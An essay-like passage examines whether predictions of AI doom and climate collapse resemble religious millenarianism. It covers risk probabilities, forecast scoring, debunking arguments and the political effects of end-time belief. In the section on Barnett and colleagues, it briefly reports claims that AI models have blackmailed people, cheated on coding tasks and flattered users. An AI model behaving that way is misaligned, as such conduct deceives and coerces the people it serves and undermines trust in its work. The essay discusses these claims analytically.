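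Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend a similar form for some climate findings. They say authors should consider grading a cause and its effect separately, particularly where a terrible outcome would almost certainly follow from a cause that may never occur. Doctors talk about swallowing poison in the same way. But under the same rules, authors who have limited evidence and low agreement shouldn't give a probability, and that describes the evidence on AI extinction fairly well. The rule would disqualify both the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares and the experts' 3 per cent.

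### Guesses with decimal points

Narayanan and Kapoor reach much the same conclusion. They see three ways to justify a probability and think none of them works for AI. The first is experience. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but the cases people compare with AI extinction, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, can't be used to estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is theory, which works for asteroids because their motion follows physical laws, while AI depends on inventions and governments. The third is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The reasons people gave in the tournament were ordinary speculation, such as that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

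They also argue, on political grounds, that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom over a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Since extinction would kill billions, even a made-up 1 per cent chance of it could seem to justify banning AI development.

The two largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object to these particular probabilities and to their use in policy. A popular reply, Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), does not answer that objection. It accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, the method of updating probabilities on evidence.

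*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) makes a better argument, that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, and a vaguer one. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1 per cent chance that AI will help to shut down the American power grid, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. The last two figures imply a risk of at least one in 100,000, which contradicts the first. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it supports the argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

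The lack of evidence also counts against low estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the ones people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. As one of their readers more or less pointed out, that is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no reference class or theory behind it.

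They are right that nobody has measured a 3 or 25 per cent risk the way scientists measure the risk from asteroids, and they sensibly prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But it doesn't follow that governments should act as if the risk were zero. A government also has to ask whether those policies would be enough if the risk were high.

### After one safe decade

Ideally, we could judge competing risk estimates by what happens. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1.

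Suppose 2030 passes safely. Anyone who said doom was certain by then was wrong and gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. A forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance scores 0.01, and one who gave it 1 per cent scores 0.0001. Both forecasters' scores look excellent, although the first thought the danger ten times as great.

A long track record won't easily distinguish prophecy from risk estimates either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. So people who habitually exaggerate very small risks can keep a good reputation.

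A careful person may not learn much from a safe decade either. Take someone who can't decide whether the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent per decade or 1 per cent, and gives each view an even chance. A safe decade has a probability of 80 per cent on the first view and 99 per cent on the second. Afterwards, the chance that the higher figure is right is

(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.45.

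Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent per decade or 1 per cent. After ten years without a catastrophe, they would give the higher figure a 45 per cent chance instead of 50. Their estimate of the risk over the next decade, averaged over both figures, would fall only from 10.5 to about 9.5 per cent. If nothing else changed, it would take fourteen safe decades for them to give the higher figure less than a 5 per cent chance.

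A sceptic would find it frustrating that this person's warning hardly changes as the years pass, even though the person has followed the evidence exactly. The Millerites, by contrast, made a prediction that anyone could check on the morning of 23 October 1844. How easily a forecast can be refuted therefore doesn't determine whether it is scientific or prophetic. Dotson's phrase about reinterpretation is a better description of what some of Miller's followers did after the prediction failed than of the prediction itself.

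The person in the example could learn faster by asking what else each view implies. Suppose the 20 per cent view also implies an 80 per cent chance of a serious AI cyberattack within the decade, and the 1 per cent view implies only a 1 per cent chance. If the decade brings neither an attack nor a catastrophe, and the two events are independent, the chance that the higher figure is right falls to about 14 per cent. People who fear a disaster that can happen only once can therefore test their view if they commit to predictions about what should happen before it.

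### Cookies at the office

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares make no commitments of this kind. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that makes simulated workplaces for training AI and aims to automate human labour, so they would lose a great deal if governments took the book's advice. They begin the paper by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. As with Andreessen, their financial interest doesn't make their argument wrong.

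Barnett and colleagues make the religious comparison much better than he does. They call the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book closer to theology than science. Belief in a flat Earth is wrong, they say, but it at least starts from observations. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares instead develop elaborate theories about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, support these theories with parables and long chains of abstract reasoning, and leave humanity a choice between solving alignment and extinction. Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody could produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, and ask only for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems.

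The two sides read the existing evidence in opposite ways. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and say this is what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all these behaviours are distinctly human, and rare. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the friendliness of most chatbots weak evidence, because companies train the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

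The cookie comparison is imperfect, because people trust the colleague partly from knowing a great deal about colleagues in general, and nobody has that experience with superintelligence. Still, the complaint has force. If bad behaviour confirms a theory and good behaviour barely counts against it, its supporters will only become more certain. Barnett and colleagues also have a similar problem. If they would classify any bad behaviour as human, it is hard to see what an AI could do to convince them that its drives were alien.

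One reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that this dispute matters, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. That seems right. Barnett and colleagues point out that Hitler, whom one chatbot imitated, was a real person, but this offers little reassurance about machines with human drives. Another reader argued that some failures may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce them in the laboratory, people dismiss the experiments as artificial.

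The most important disagreement is about trial and error. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer by fixing what went wrong, and Barnett and colleagues say AI companies made language models far more obedient the same way. They expect this to continue, because AI will pass through many stages between helpless and all-powerful. They note that Microsoft is already in between, because nobody could easily shut it down and it couldn't take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would survive the first serious failure with a superintelligence. Nobody can tell from experience who is right, because every failure so far has been survivable.

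So "unfalsifiable" is slightly too strong. If people built superintelligences with current methods and lived safely beside them for decades, Yudkowsky and Soares would have been wrong. But that test would come too late to guide the decision about whether to build them. Until then, they can only say what they expect from the next few generations of models, and how far they would change their minds if it didn't happen. Their confidence limits how far a failed prediction should move them. Someone who is 99 per cent sure, and then sees evidence five times as likely if they are wrong, should still be 95 per cent sure.

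## Whether resemblance to religion counts against a warning

Critics who dismiss a warning because it sounds religious rarely set out their whole argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The movement that gives the warning shares features with millenarian movements.
2. The predictions of millenarian movements have failed.
3. So the warning is probably false.

The climate and AI movements both share some features with millenarian religion. Few members seem to expect a perfected life after the disaster, but a critic can still be suspicious of their urgency and their sense of having a special task.

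The claim about past failures is also true. Christ did not return in October 1844, and God did not save Müntzer's army. But the Millerites got their date from the Book of Daniel, and Müntzer relied on what he took to be God's promise. Their lack of evidence about the event explains their failure better than their urgency does. Such failures don't count against a warning based on evidence, just as years of bad horoscopes are no reason to ignore a weather forecast.

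So the conclusion doesn't follow unless the critic adds that the shared features made the earlier predictions fail, or at least that false alarms have these features much more often than true ones do.

### Demand and supply

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor makes a historical case for suspicion, arguing that people haven't always expected technology to destroy them. Benjamin Franklin watched early balloon flights, realised that air power would transform war, and hoped it would persuade kings that war was foolish. In the nineteenth century, intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but the public hardly noticed.

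That changed after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Bombers destroyed large parts of many cities, but Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Since 1945 the expected cause of the end has kept changing. People feared nuclear blasts, then worldwide fallout, then a "nuclear winter" in which soot from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests. Fears about industry moved from overpopulation and exhausted resources to pollution and global warming, and AI is the latest addition. Landau-Taylor thinks people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse when it hasn't arrived after 20 or 30 years, usually without anyone having refuted the prediction.

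He also describes how such fears spread. Experts identify something that would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, with careful caveats, and activists, journalists and novelists repeat the description without the caveats. He concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

A warning's resemblance to religion seems to be a reason for suspicion, but the warning still has to be examined. Similarly, demand for Rembrandts exceeds the supply, which is one reason people forge them, so a sensible buyer will be suspicious of one at a car-boot sale but still has to look at the painting. Landau-Taylor concedes in Palladium that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately from the trend. He also accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. He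 does not equate these fears with millenarianism, since millenarians expected a permanent utopia, but he thinks the psychological effects on believers are remarkably similar.

In his brief assessment of AI, he says that doom writers jump from "possible in principle" to "soon", and that their graphs are based on little more than a shared feeling. That was a reasonable complaint about some early forecasts, but METR's time-horizon measurements are better evidence than a feeling, at least about how fast AI is improving.

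Some of the alarms in Landau-Taylor's history are not failed predictions. Ehrlich's famines were due in the 1970s and didn't come, but nuclear winter is predicted to follow a large nuclear war, and nobody has fought one. Landau-Taylor has a better argument against the theory, which is that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere much faster than the models had predicted. That is a good reason to doubt the theory, and it would be just as good if nobody had raised a false alarm before.

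### Which alarms to count

The record also depends on which predictions a critic includes. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a student of philosophy and religious studies, groups AI warnings with religious prophecies but leaves out climate warnings. The student is responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) within a century at 10 per cent from AI and about 0.1 per cent from climate change. The student thinks religious stories have distorted this ranking and that effective altruists should give climate change higher priority than AI.

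The student argues that climate scientists extend processes they already observe, and that their models have predicted well. AI forecasters, like evangelicals who expect the end times, predict a sudden break in history and a life in perfect new bodies. They also have a poor record. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill found that most people in AI research were disappointed with the previous 25 years, and in 1992 Japan ended a much-publicised project on which a ministry had spent $850 million. The student is 95 per cent confident that the religious parallel is real and should reduce the credibility of AI warnings, but is unsure by how much.

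That record is out of date, and it consists of promises about AI, not warnings. The researchers who disappointed Lighthill had promised useful machines too soon, but their error is not evidence about whether a very capable machine would be safe. More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate progress. One reader of the essay pointed out that AI had already improved faster on standard tests than forecasters expected, and the student agreed that this made the risk somewhat more credible.

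Another reader, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, objected that environmentalism has strong apocalyptic tendencies too, and cited research by Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky that compares parts of the environmental movement with religious sects. The reader also thought the student had compared the two records unfairly. Many predictions about the early stages of climate change have come true, but so have many about the speed of AI progress, and neither catastrophe has happened. The student replied, correctly, that environmentalists don't promise a virtual heaven, but the people who do are mostly AI optimists.

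If parts of environmentalism can resemble a sect while the temperature projections remain good, the argument from resemblance is weak, because a sound warning can attract people who behave like believers. A student who trusts climate scientists because of the quality of their evidence gains very little from also comparing their warning with religion.

*The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) had made a similar comparison on the same forum. It discusses claims that "a god-like creature is coming, possibly quite soon", and that it will bring heaven on earth if people prepare properly and destroy them if they don't. Such claims have an abysmal record. A reader suggested other comparisons in the comments. A physicist in 1942 might have warned that atomic weapons were coming, in ten years or a hundred. A doctor in January 2020 might have said that a new disease would kill millions unless the authorities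 locked down a province. A scout in 1519 might have told the Aztecs that strangers had landed in giant boats, and been ignored because their priests' warnings about the sun had always been wrong.

The reader picked these cases because the danger was real, so the cases can't show how often such warnings are right. But Briggs picked his cases for their resemblance to a messiah story, which nearly guaranteed a list of failures. The reader doubted that this "base-rate tennis" is very useful compared with studying the details of each danger.

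Briggs said he wasn't trying to talk anyone out of worrying about AI. He later praised another reader's suggestion that the danger may be real but so strange that people explain it with stories they already know, such as the Christian one about a messiah. The resemblance to religion would then come from how people describe the danger. Many Europeans in the fourteenth century described the plague as a punishment from God, but the plague was real and killed perhaps a third of Europe's population.

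The broadest comparison is with every fear of anything new, but such fears can be correct. Machines did put a great many handloom weavers out of work, for example. *the doomers were right*, by the blogger algon33, sets out a version of the comparison in which the path of innovation is lined with the "skulls of would be doomsayers", who warned that television would destroy reading, that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work.

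The coffee example isn't much better. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), an Astral Codex Ten Podcast reading of his essay, the blogger Scott Alexander observes that kings feared coffee houses would breed revolution, and were right. He can't understand why anyone finds a single false alarm persuasive, when people took other dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, too lightly. To draw a rule of thumb from such examples, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than real dangers that people ignored, and he doubts that anyone has.

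Alexander admits that people on his own side argue in a similar way. They like to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. *Don't Worry* is a commentary on another example, a 1940 Scientific American article titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which reassured readers that experiments with uranium would not end in an explosion. Five years later a uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima. But neither a single failed reassurance nor a single failed alarm proves much about other warnings.

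### Alarms that people acted on

Anyone who counts failed warnings also has to decide how to count those that led people to prevent the disaster. A critic who asks only whether the disaster happened would count the chemists' warnings about the ozone layer as failures, along with Paul Ehrlich's predictions of mass famine.

In Palladium, Landau-Taylor lists the replacement of ozone-depleting gases among the problems that the normal operation of industry could solve. But he also says that most wealthy countries made cleaner equipment compulsory in the 1970s. They would hardly have done that if nobody had complained about smog and filthy rivers, so some of the alarms in his history were true, and people acted on them.

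*Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about how to answer people who dismiss AI warnings, suggests counting only predictions that many relevant experts supported. Will Petillo, who wrote this part, lists four such predictions. He considers the warning of a population crisis false. He thinks the hole in the ozone layer and nuclear war were real dangers that international cooperation averted, though a nuclear war could still happen. He thinks climate change would probably have been a doomsday threat if nobody had done anything.

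Expert warnings do fairly well on this list, but Petillo compiled it from memory, and his verdicts on three of the four depend on what would have happened if people had acted differently. The list can't support the post's conclusion that people should assume by default that the AI danger is real.

It can be very hard to tell what a warning prevented. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The repairs may have prevented failures, but many small businesses that had repaired nothing also came through unharmed. Unless someone can show what would have happened without the repairs, the case is poor evidence for either side. The Millerites can't claim that their warning prevented what it predicted, because they expected Christ to come whatever anybody did.

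### No one left to keep the record

Nobody would survive to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, written in reply to Briggs, treats this as the best answer to people who cite failed prophecies. It borrows the term "anthropic shadow" from Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. People can look back only from a world in which humanity has survived, so their history will contain no human extinctions whether the risk was high or low. Estimates based on that history may therefore be too low.

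A reader disputed this with an example about a coin. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin hundreds of times, and an assistant may paint a blue tile red if the coin ever lands heads. People whose tile is still blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias implies. But a person with the full list of tosses should still estimate the bias by counting heads. The tile's colour adds no information, because the coin affects the tile only through the tosses. The reader argued that, in the same way, people who already know which catastrophes have happened learn nothing more about the risk from being alive.

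The post's author replied that people with red tiles can still look at them, whereas dead people observe nothing. The reader couldn't see why this difference should change the arithmetic, and the discussion ended there.

Survivorship bias hides only disasters that kill everyone. Famines and state collapses leave survivors to write about them, so the bias can't excuse earlier failed forecasts of social collapse. If the risk of extinction had been high, there would probably also be signs of near misses, but one reader thought the scientific record contains few, if any, from asteroids or supervolcanoes.

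However, even a perfectly reliable record of the past would contain no superintelligence. We can't use it to judge whether superintelligence would be dangerous, just as a man who has never driven can't use his lack of accidents to judge whether he is a good driver.

### From 5 per cent to 3.4, or to 0.6

A calculation shows how much resemblance to religion could matter. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how often true and false alarms have religious features.

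Suppose someone gives a warning a 5 per cent chance of being true before considering what the movement behind it is like. In 1,000 such warnings, 50 would be true and 950 false. If 60 per cent of true alarms and 90 per cent of false ones have the religious features, then 30 true alarms and 855 false ones have them. The chance that a warning with the features is true is

30 ÷ (30 + 855) ≈ 3.4 per cent.

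If only 10 per cent of true alarms have the features, 5 true alarms and 855 false ones have them, and the chance is

5 ÷ (5 + 855) ≈ 0.6 per cent.

The same assumptions also give the chance that a warning without the features is true.

| Illustrative assumption | Before looking | Features present | Features absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 60% of true alarms and 90% of false ones | 5% | 3.4% | 17% |
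| In 10% of true alarms and 90% of false ones | 5% | 0.6% | 32% |

Which row is more realistic depends on the feature. Urgency is common in both true and false alarms. A date from scripture, or a promise that only believers will survive, should be far rarer in true alarms. The climate and AI movements mostly express urgency without making such a promise. A critic who thinks a promise of salvation is a strong sign of a false alarm should therefore be somewhat less suspicious of movements that don't make one.

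The critic also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who chose 5 per cent because so many earlier alarms were false shouldn't lower the figure again for the same reason.

Direct evidence about the danger can easily outweigh the resemblance. An observation ten times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false would raise a probability of 3.4 per cent to about 26 per cent, and one of 0.6 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

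In this example, the warning was already probably false, with a 5 per cent chance of being true, before anyone mentioned religion. A warning that is probably false can still be unsafe to ignore. Few people would board a plane with a 0.6 per cent chance of crashing.

### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

Other critics base their case on an idea's origins rather than on the record of similar predictions. The philosopher Karl Löwith made the classic argument of this kind about the modern belief in progress in *Meaning in History* (1949). He called that belief a secularised form of eschatology, the doctrine of the last things. The ancient Greeks thought history moved in cycles, while Jews and Christians gave it a beginning, a direction and a final fulfilment. In Löwith's view, thinkers such as Hegel and Marx kept the direction and the fulfilment but removed God. Moynihan calls the strategy "genealogical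 undermining" because it attacks an idea by revealing that its origins have nothing to do with reason.

The best-known reply is Hans Blumenberg's *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; first published in German in 1966). His translator, Robert Wallace, summarises two objections. Christians expected God to end history from outside, whereas progress happens within it. For most of the Christian era they also feared the end more than they hoped for it, which gave them little encouragement to build a better world.

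The other objection is that the idea of progress has a better explanation. In the seventeenth century, scientists stopped treating Aristotle as the final authority and began to see knowledge as a joint project that would take generations. Writers also stopped seeing ancient literature as a permanent model of perfection. People then extended the idea of improvement to technology and society.

That explains why people thought progress was possible, but not why Hegel and Marx thought it was inevitable. Blumenberg's explanation was "reoccupation". Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole meant. After they gave up the Christian answer, they still felt obliged to answer the question, so they stretched the modest idea of possible progress into a theory of all history.

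Torbidoni's *Secularization, a valid category?* (2020) argues that Blumenberg attacked a straw man. According to the paper, he treated secularisation like the confiscation of church land, in which the same property passes from its rightful owner to somebody else. Löwith objected that ideas don't have legitimate owners in that sense, and that "secularise" means moving a hope from the next world into this one.

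Torbidoni is probably right that Löwith and Blumenberg were closer than Blumenberg claimed. But even if Löwith was completely right about where people got the idea that things could improve, far fewer children die in infancy now than in 1800.

Blumenberg's distinction is more useful for judging a warning, because it separates a factual claim from an old question that people use the claim to answer. For example, it is a factual claim that carbon dioxide warms the planet. People who see that warming as history's verdict on industrial civilisation are using the claim to answer a question that Christianity left behind. Others can reject that interpretation and still need to do something about carbon dioxide.

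### What a debunking argument needs

The origins of a belief can sometimes be a good reason to give it up. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) gives the example of someone who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that the writer made it up and knew nothing about any such planet. That person should stop believing the book.

Korman finds two premises in arguments of this kind. The explanatory premise is that the belief has no suitable connection to the facts it is about. The epistemic premise is that a belief without such a connection is unjustified. Even if both premises are true, the belief may still be true by luck, since the events in the book could be happening somewhere. So a critic who debunks a warning has removed the reason for believing it, but hasn't shown that it is "probably false".

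The philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes whether a debunking story is true from what would follow if it were. Freud traced belief in God to guilt in a prehistoric "primal horde". Few scientists now take the story seriously, but Boudry thinks it would have damaged religious belief if true. Repressed guilt is what the philosopher Guy Kahane calls an "off-track process", one that doesn't follow the facts. A need for meaning would be off-track too, so it would be damaging to show that people believe in climate collapse or AI doom only because they need meaning, but critics usually suggest this without showing it.

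It would be very hard to show that belief in global warming is unconnected to the facts. Scientists believe the world is warming largely because thermometers show that it is, so the warming itself helps to explain the belief. Activists who have never seen the measurements can still rely on them indirectly, through scientists they trust. Bendell's belief that societies will inevitably collapse is easier to attack, because the measurements don't establish it.

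AI doom is more complicated, because a superintelligence that doesn't exist can't have caused anyone to believe in it. Tomorrow's storm hasn't caused today's forecast either, but Korman describes a reply that works for forecasts, in which a third fact explains both the belief and what it is about. Low pressure over the sea, for example, can lead to both the forecast and the storm.

Doom writers need such a fact, and their main candidate is that training gives AI systems goals nobody intended. If that is true and is part of why they expect disaster, their belief isn't disconnected from the facts. Barnett and colleagues deny that the behaviour of current systems supports this claim. A critic who wants to debunk the belief therefore has to settle much the same dispute about evidence that the debunking argument was supposed to avoid.

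Yudkowsky feared superintelligence long before today's AI systems existed, so their behaviour can't be what first convinced him it was dangerous. It could still be a good reason for him to keep believing so. Similarly, a doctor who first disliked smoking because of the smell could later oppose it because of the cancer statistics.

Debunking arguments can also apply to the people who make them. Some people might believe in doom because they need a sense of meaning, and others might dismiss it because they want to avoid worrying.

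### Enjoying doom and believing in it

People may believe predictions of doom because they enjoy stories about the end of the world, rather than because of the evidence. In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, a 2024 post on an Oxford University ethics blog, the philosopher Neil Levy considers how much this explains. He accepts that people find such stories attractive and should be a little more suspicious of them for that reason. But he distinguishes people who enjoy predictions of doom from people who believe them.

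In an international Ipsos poll in May 2012, 8 per cent of respondents named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, as the date of the apocalypse. Hardly any of them seem to have taken out large loans, although they would never have had to repay them if the world ended. Levy judges belief by what people do and by the evidence they accept. He thinks many people who say aliens built the pyramids aren't really concerned with whether it is true, because they accept evidence as weak as their own inability to see how else the pyramids could have been built.

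He suspects that some members of the public enjoy predictions of climate breakdown in the same way, but that climate scientists don't. Well-funded sceptics examine the scientists' work, which forces them to meet an unusually high standard of evidence. Some of the scientists are anxious about the future or have decided not to have children.

Levy also argues that true believers have always been rare, even in millennial cults. Thousands of people were associated with the Millerites, but he says there are only a few, largely anecdotal, reports of members abandoning their businesses. Breakthrough Journal, by contrast, says many left their fields unsown. If Levy is right, the appeal of a story can't easily explain why a whole profession would sincerely expect catastrophe. He adds that Ehrlich convinced relatively few experts and that in the 1970s almost none predicted an ice age, though sceptics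 often cite both as failures of expert opinion.

Sacrifice for a belief is better evidence that the believer is sincere than that the belief is true. A Millerite who let his crops rot was as sincere as any climate scientist. The scientists have a stronger claim to trust because they have exposed their evidence to people who want to prove them wrong.

Levy thought it was probably too soon to judge the experts who predict AI doom. Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic, seems to have meant his warning. It is harder to tell with people who say AI might kill everyone but keep building it. They may enjoy the drama without quite believing their own warnings, or they may believe them and think somebody less careful would take their place.

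## Whether end-time belief endangers democratic politics

People can respond terribly to a real danger. After Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, the American government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. Whether or not the warnings are true, critics who think end-time movements threaten democracy have to show that expecting the end makes people more willing to override elections, courts or other people's rights.

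### Cohn's line from Müntzer to Stalin

Cohn supplied the historical case. Müntzer preached in 1524 that the godless had no right to live unless the elect allowed it. Ten years later the Anabaptists of Münster drove out everyone who refused a second baptism, and Bockelson executed people who opposed him. In a passage that Skrimshire quotes, Cohn describes a revolutionary millenarianism that survived underground for centuries, flared up on the margins of the English Civil War and the French Revolution, and became secular in the nineteenth century. Believers who had once appealed to the will of God now appealed to the purposes of History, but "the demand itself remained unchanged". On this account, Nazism and Stalinism descend from this tradition.

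It is plausible that someone who thinks perfection is within reach, and that a particular class or race is blocking it, could justify doing almost anything to remove that group. It is harder to show that Nazism and communism inherited their ideas from medieval sects. East Germany's communists put Müntzer's portrait on their five-mark banknote, but they could admire him without getting their politics from him. Hitler and Stalin also had secret police and modern armies, which no medieval sect had.

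At least one group with strongly millenarian beliefs defied the Nazis. Skrimshire says Jehovah's Witnesses can be called millenarians because they await a literal paradise on earth. In Germany they refused to serve in Hitler's army or give the Nazi salute, and the regime sent thousands of them to prisons and concentration camps.

The political philosopher John Gray extended Cohn's argument in *Black Mass* (2007). In Skrimshire's summary, Gray counts American-style global capitalism and the politics of climate change among the heirs of millenarianism. Each promises salvation and a new utopia, though not all of them share the commitment to violence. Gray thinks attempting a planetary solution to climate change is delusional because it depends on myths of "teleology and ultimate harmony".

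A category that includes both Stalin and free-market economists is too broad to explain much about why some movements kill people. Governments also don't need harmony to deal with a planetary problem. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, even though they still had missiles pointed at each other.

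### The Diggers

Skrimshire replies to Cohn and Gray that violence is not essential to millenarian belief. His main counterexample is Winstanley's Diggers, who were explicitly pacifist. In 1649 they began growing vegetables on common land in Surrey. Local landowners sent men to beat them and burn their houses, and the colony lasted about a year.

The Diggers are a good but imperfect example. Skrimshire acknowledges that one historian denies Winstanley was consistently a Christian millenarian. In 1652, after the colony had failed, Winstanley also published a plan for an ideal commonwealth that prescribed death for anyone who bought or sold land. But the Diggers themselves acted peacefully, and one peaceful group is enough to refute the claim that millenarians always turn violent.

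Cohn's cases can't show how often millenarian groups turn violent, because he set out to study revolutionary groups and left out most of the quiet ones. A proper estimate would need a list of millenarian groups chosen without regard to whether they had killed anyone.

Skrimshire also draws on the social theorist Alberto Toscano, who argues that liberals have long used words such as "fanatic" and "millenarian" to discredit people who threatened the existing order, including opponents of slavery and campaigners for civil rights. That is a reason to ask an accuser for evidence of what the group has done, though it doesn't make every accusation of fanaticism wrong.

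### States of emergency

In *Against Climate Emergency* (2018), the geographer Mike Hulme objected to the language of emergency. According to Skrimshire, Hulme worries that this language comes dangerously close to that of political states of emergency, in which governments suppress democratic processes and civil liberties. A government may find it easier to skip debate once it has convinced people that time is running out.

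Skrimshire shares the worry, and finds its worst form in the work of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt held that the sovereign must step outside the normal law in an emergency, and he despised parliaments for debating matters that he thought required a decision. He also revived the katechon, or restrainer, a figure from the second letter to the Thessalonians who holds back lawlessness until the end. A ruler who claims that role can excuse nearly anything as necessary to prevent something worse. Skrimshire warns that the figure is "too easily applied to political figures for different strategic reasons".

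The sects Cohn described wanted to bring on the final struggle. Most climate and AI campaigners, like Schmitt's restrainer, want to prevent the end, so Hulme's objection fits them better than Cohn's history does.

There is some evidence that end-time belief endangers democratic politics. In 2010 James Lovelock said that climate change might require putting "democracy on hold for a while". But the British Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency in 2019 did not suspend anyone's rights. Parliament then set a target of net-zero emissions by 2050, which Extinction Rebellion considered much too slow.

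Skrimshire presents the movement's demand for a citizens' assembly as its safeguard against authoritarian emergency measures. The safeguard is only partial, because voters can't remove an assembly chosen by lot, and elected politicians would lose some of their power to its unaccountable members. Still, a few months of discussion among randomly chosen citizens is very different from the rule by sovereign decision that Schmitt wanted in an emergency.

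### Why Flannery would drop "climate apocalypse"

The religion scholar Frances Flannery has almost the opposite fear, which is that talk of the end makes people do nothing. Flannery (2024), in *Why We Must Stop Saying “Climate Apocalypse”*, argues that the word "apocalypse" carries associations from centuries of Jewish and Christian stories, and that these affect people who have never read Revelation. She describes five ways in which they encourage passivity:

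- The climate version keeps the destruction and leaves out the new world that follows, so it overwhelms people.
- It encourages Christians who already expect the end to see disasters as signs of it. In a 2010 survey, 41 per cent of Americans thought Jesus would probably return by 2050.
- In the older stories human effort can't mend the world, so people wait for somebody to rescue them, such as an inventor.
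- The stories save the innocent and punish the wicked, which climate change won't do.
- They blame a cosmic evil, which lets the people who burn the fuel off too lightly.

Flannery has little direct evidence for her theory. She cites a 2021 survey in which 56 per cent of young people agreed that humanity is doomed, but they could have reached that view by reading about floods and fires, without anybody using the word "apocalypse". She also cites a 2022 poll of 1,031 people, in which disruptive but non-violent protest reduced support for action on climate change among 46 per cent and increased it among 13 per cent. That result counts against tactics such as throwing soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, but Flannery's theory is about the effect of a phrase. A better test would give two groups the same article, with "apocalypse" in only one version, and then see which group took more action.

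Flannery also thinks the phrase encourages people to divide the world into good and evil, which can sometimes lead to violence. Passivity and violence are odd effects to attribute to the same phrase, though it might make most people give up and still enrage a few.

She prefers Greta Thunberg's "our house is on fire" because people know what to do about a fire and the comparison helps them think. Hulme might not think it much better, since a fire leaves no time for a vote.

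### When democracy becomes a nuisance

Taylor Dotson's essay in Breakthrough Journal makes the political charge more directly. He argues that people who believe the planet's survival is at stake conclude that ordinary politics is no longer enough, and start to see radical proposals as necessary and opponents as obstacles. "Inconvenient truths make democracy into a nuisance", he writes. He applies this to what he calls avertive apocalypticists, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone hoping for the disaster.

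He offers few examples. They include Lovelock's remark and the fact that some researchers on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have wondered whether they should be able to prescribe and oversee national policies. That would give unelected scientists a great deal of power, but the panel still only advises governments, which often ignore it.

Dotson criticises the critics of doom as strongly as he does the doomists. In Breakthrough Journal, he argues that these critics tend to blame the troubles of environmental politics on doomists' decadence, much as doomists blame everything on capitalism. He says they also assume that politics will become sensible once someone exposes the false prophets, which he regards as another story of redemption.

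Dotson would rather involve alarmed people in local decisions. Someone who believes that only corporate greed stands in the way of renewable energy might think differently after a hearing with farmers and bird lovers about where to put the turbines. He doesn't expect such meetings to settle much at first, but he hopes people will learn that those who disagree with them can be reasonable. This seems sensible for wind farms but would be harder to arrange for AI, because a few companies make most of the important decisions in private.

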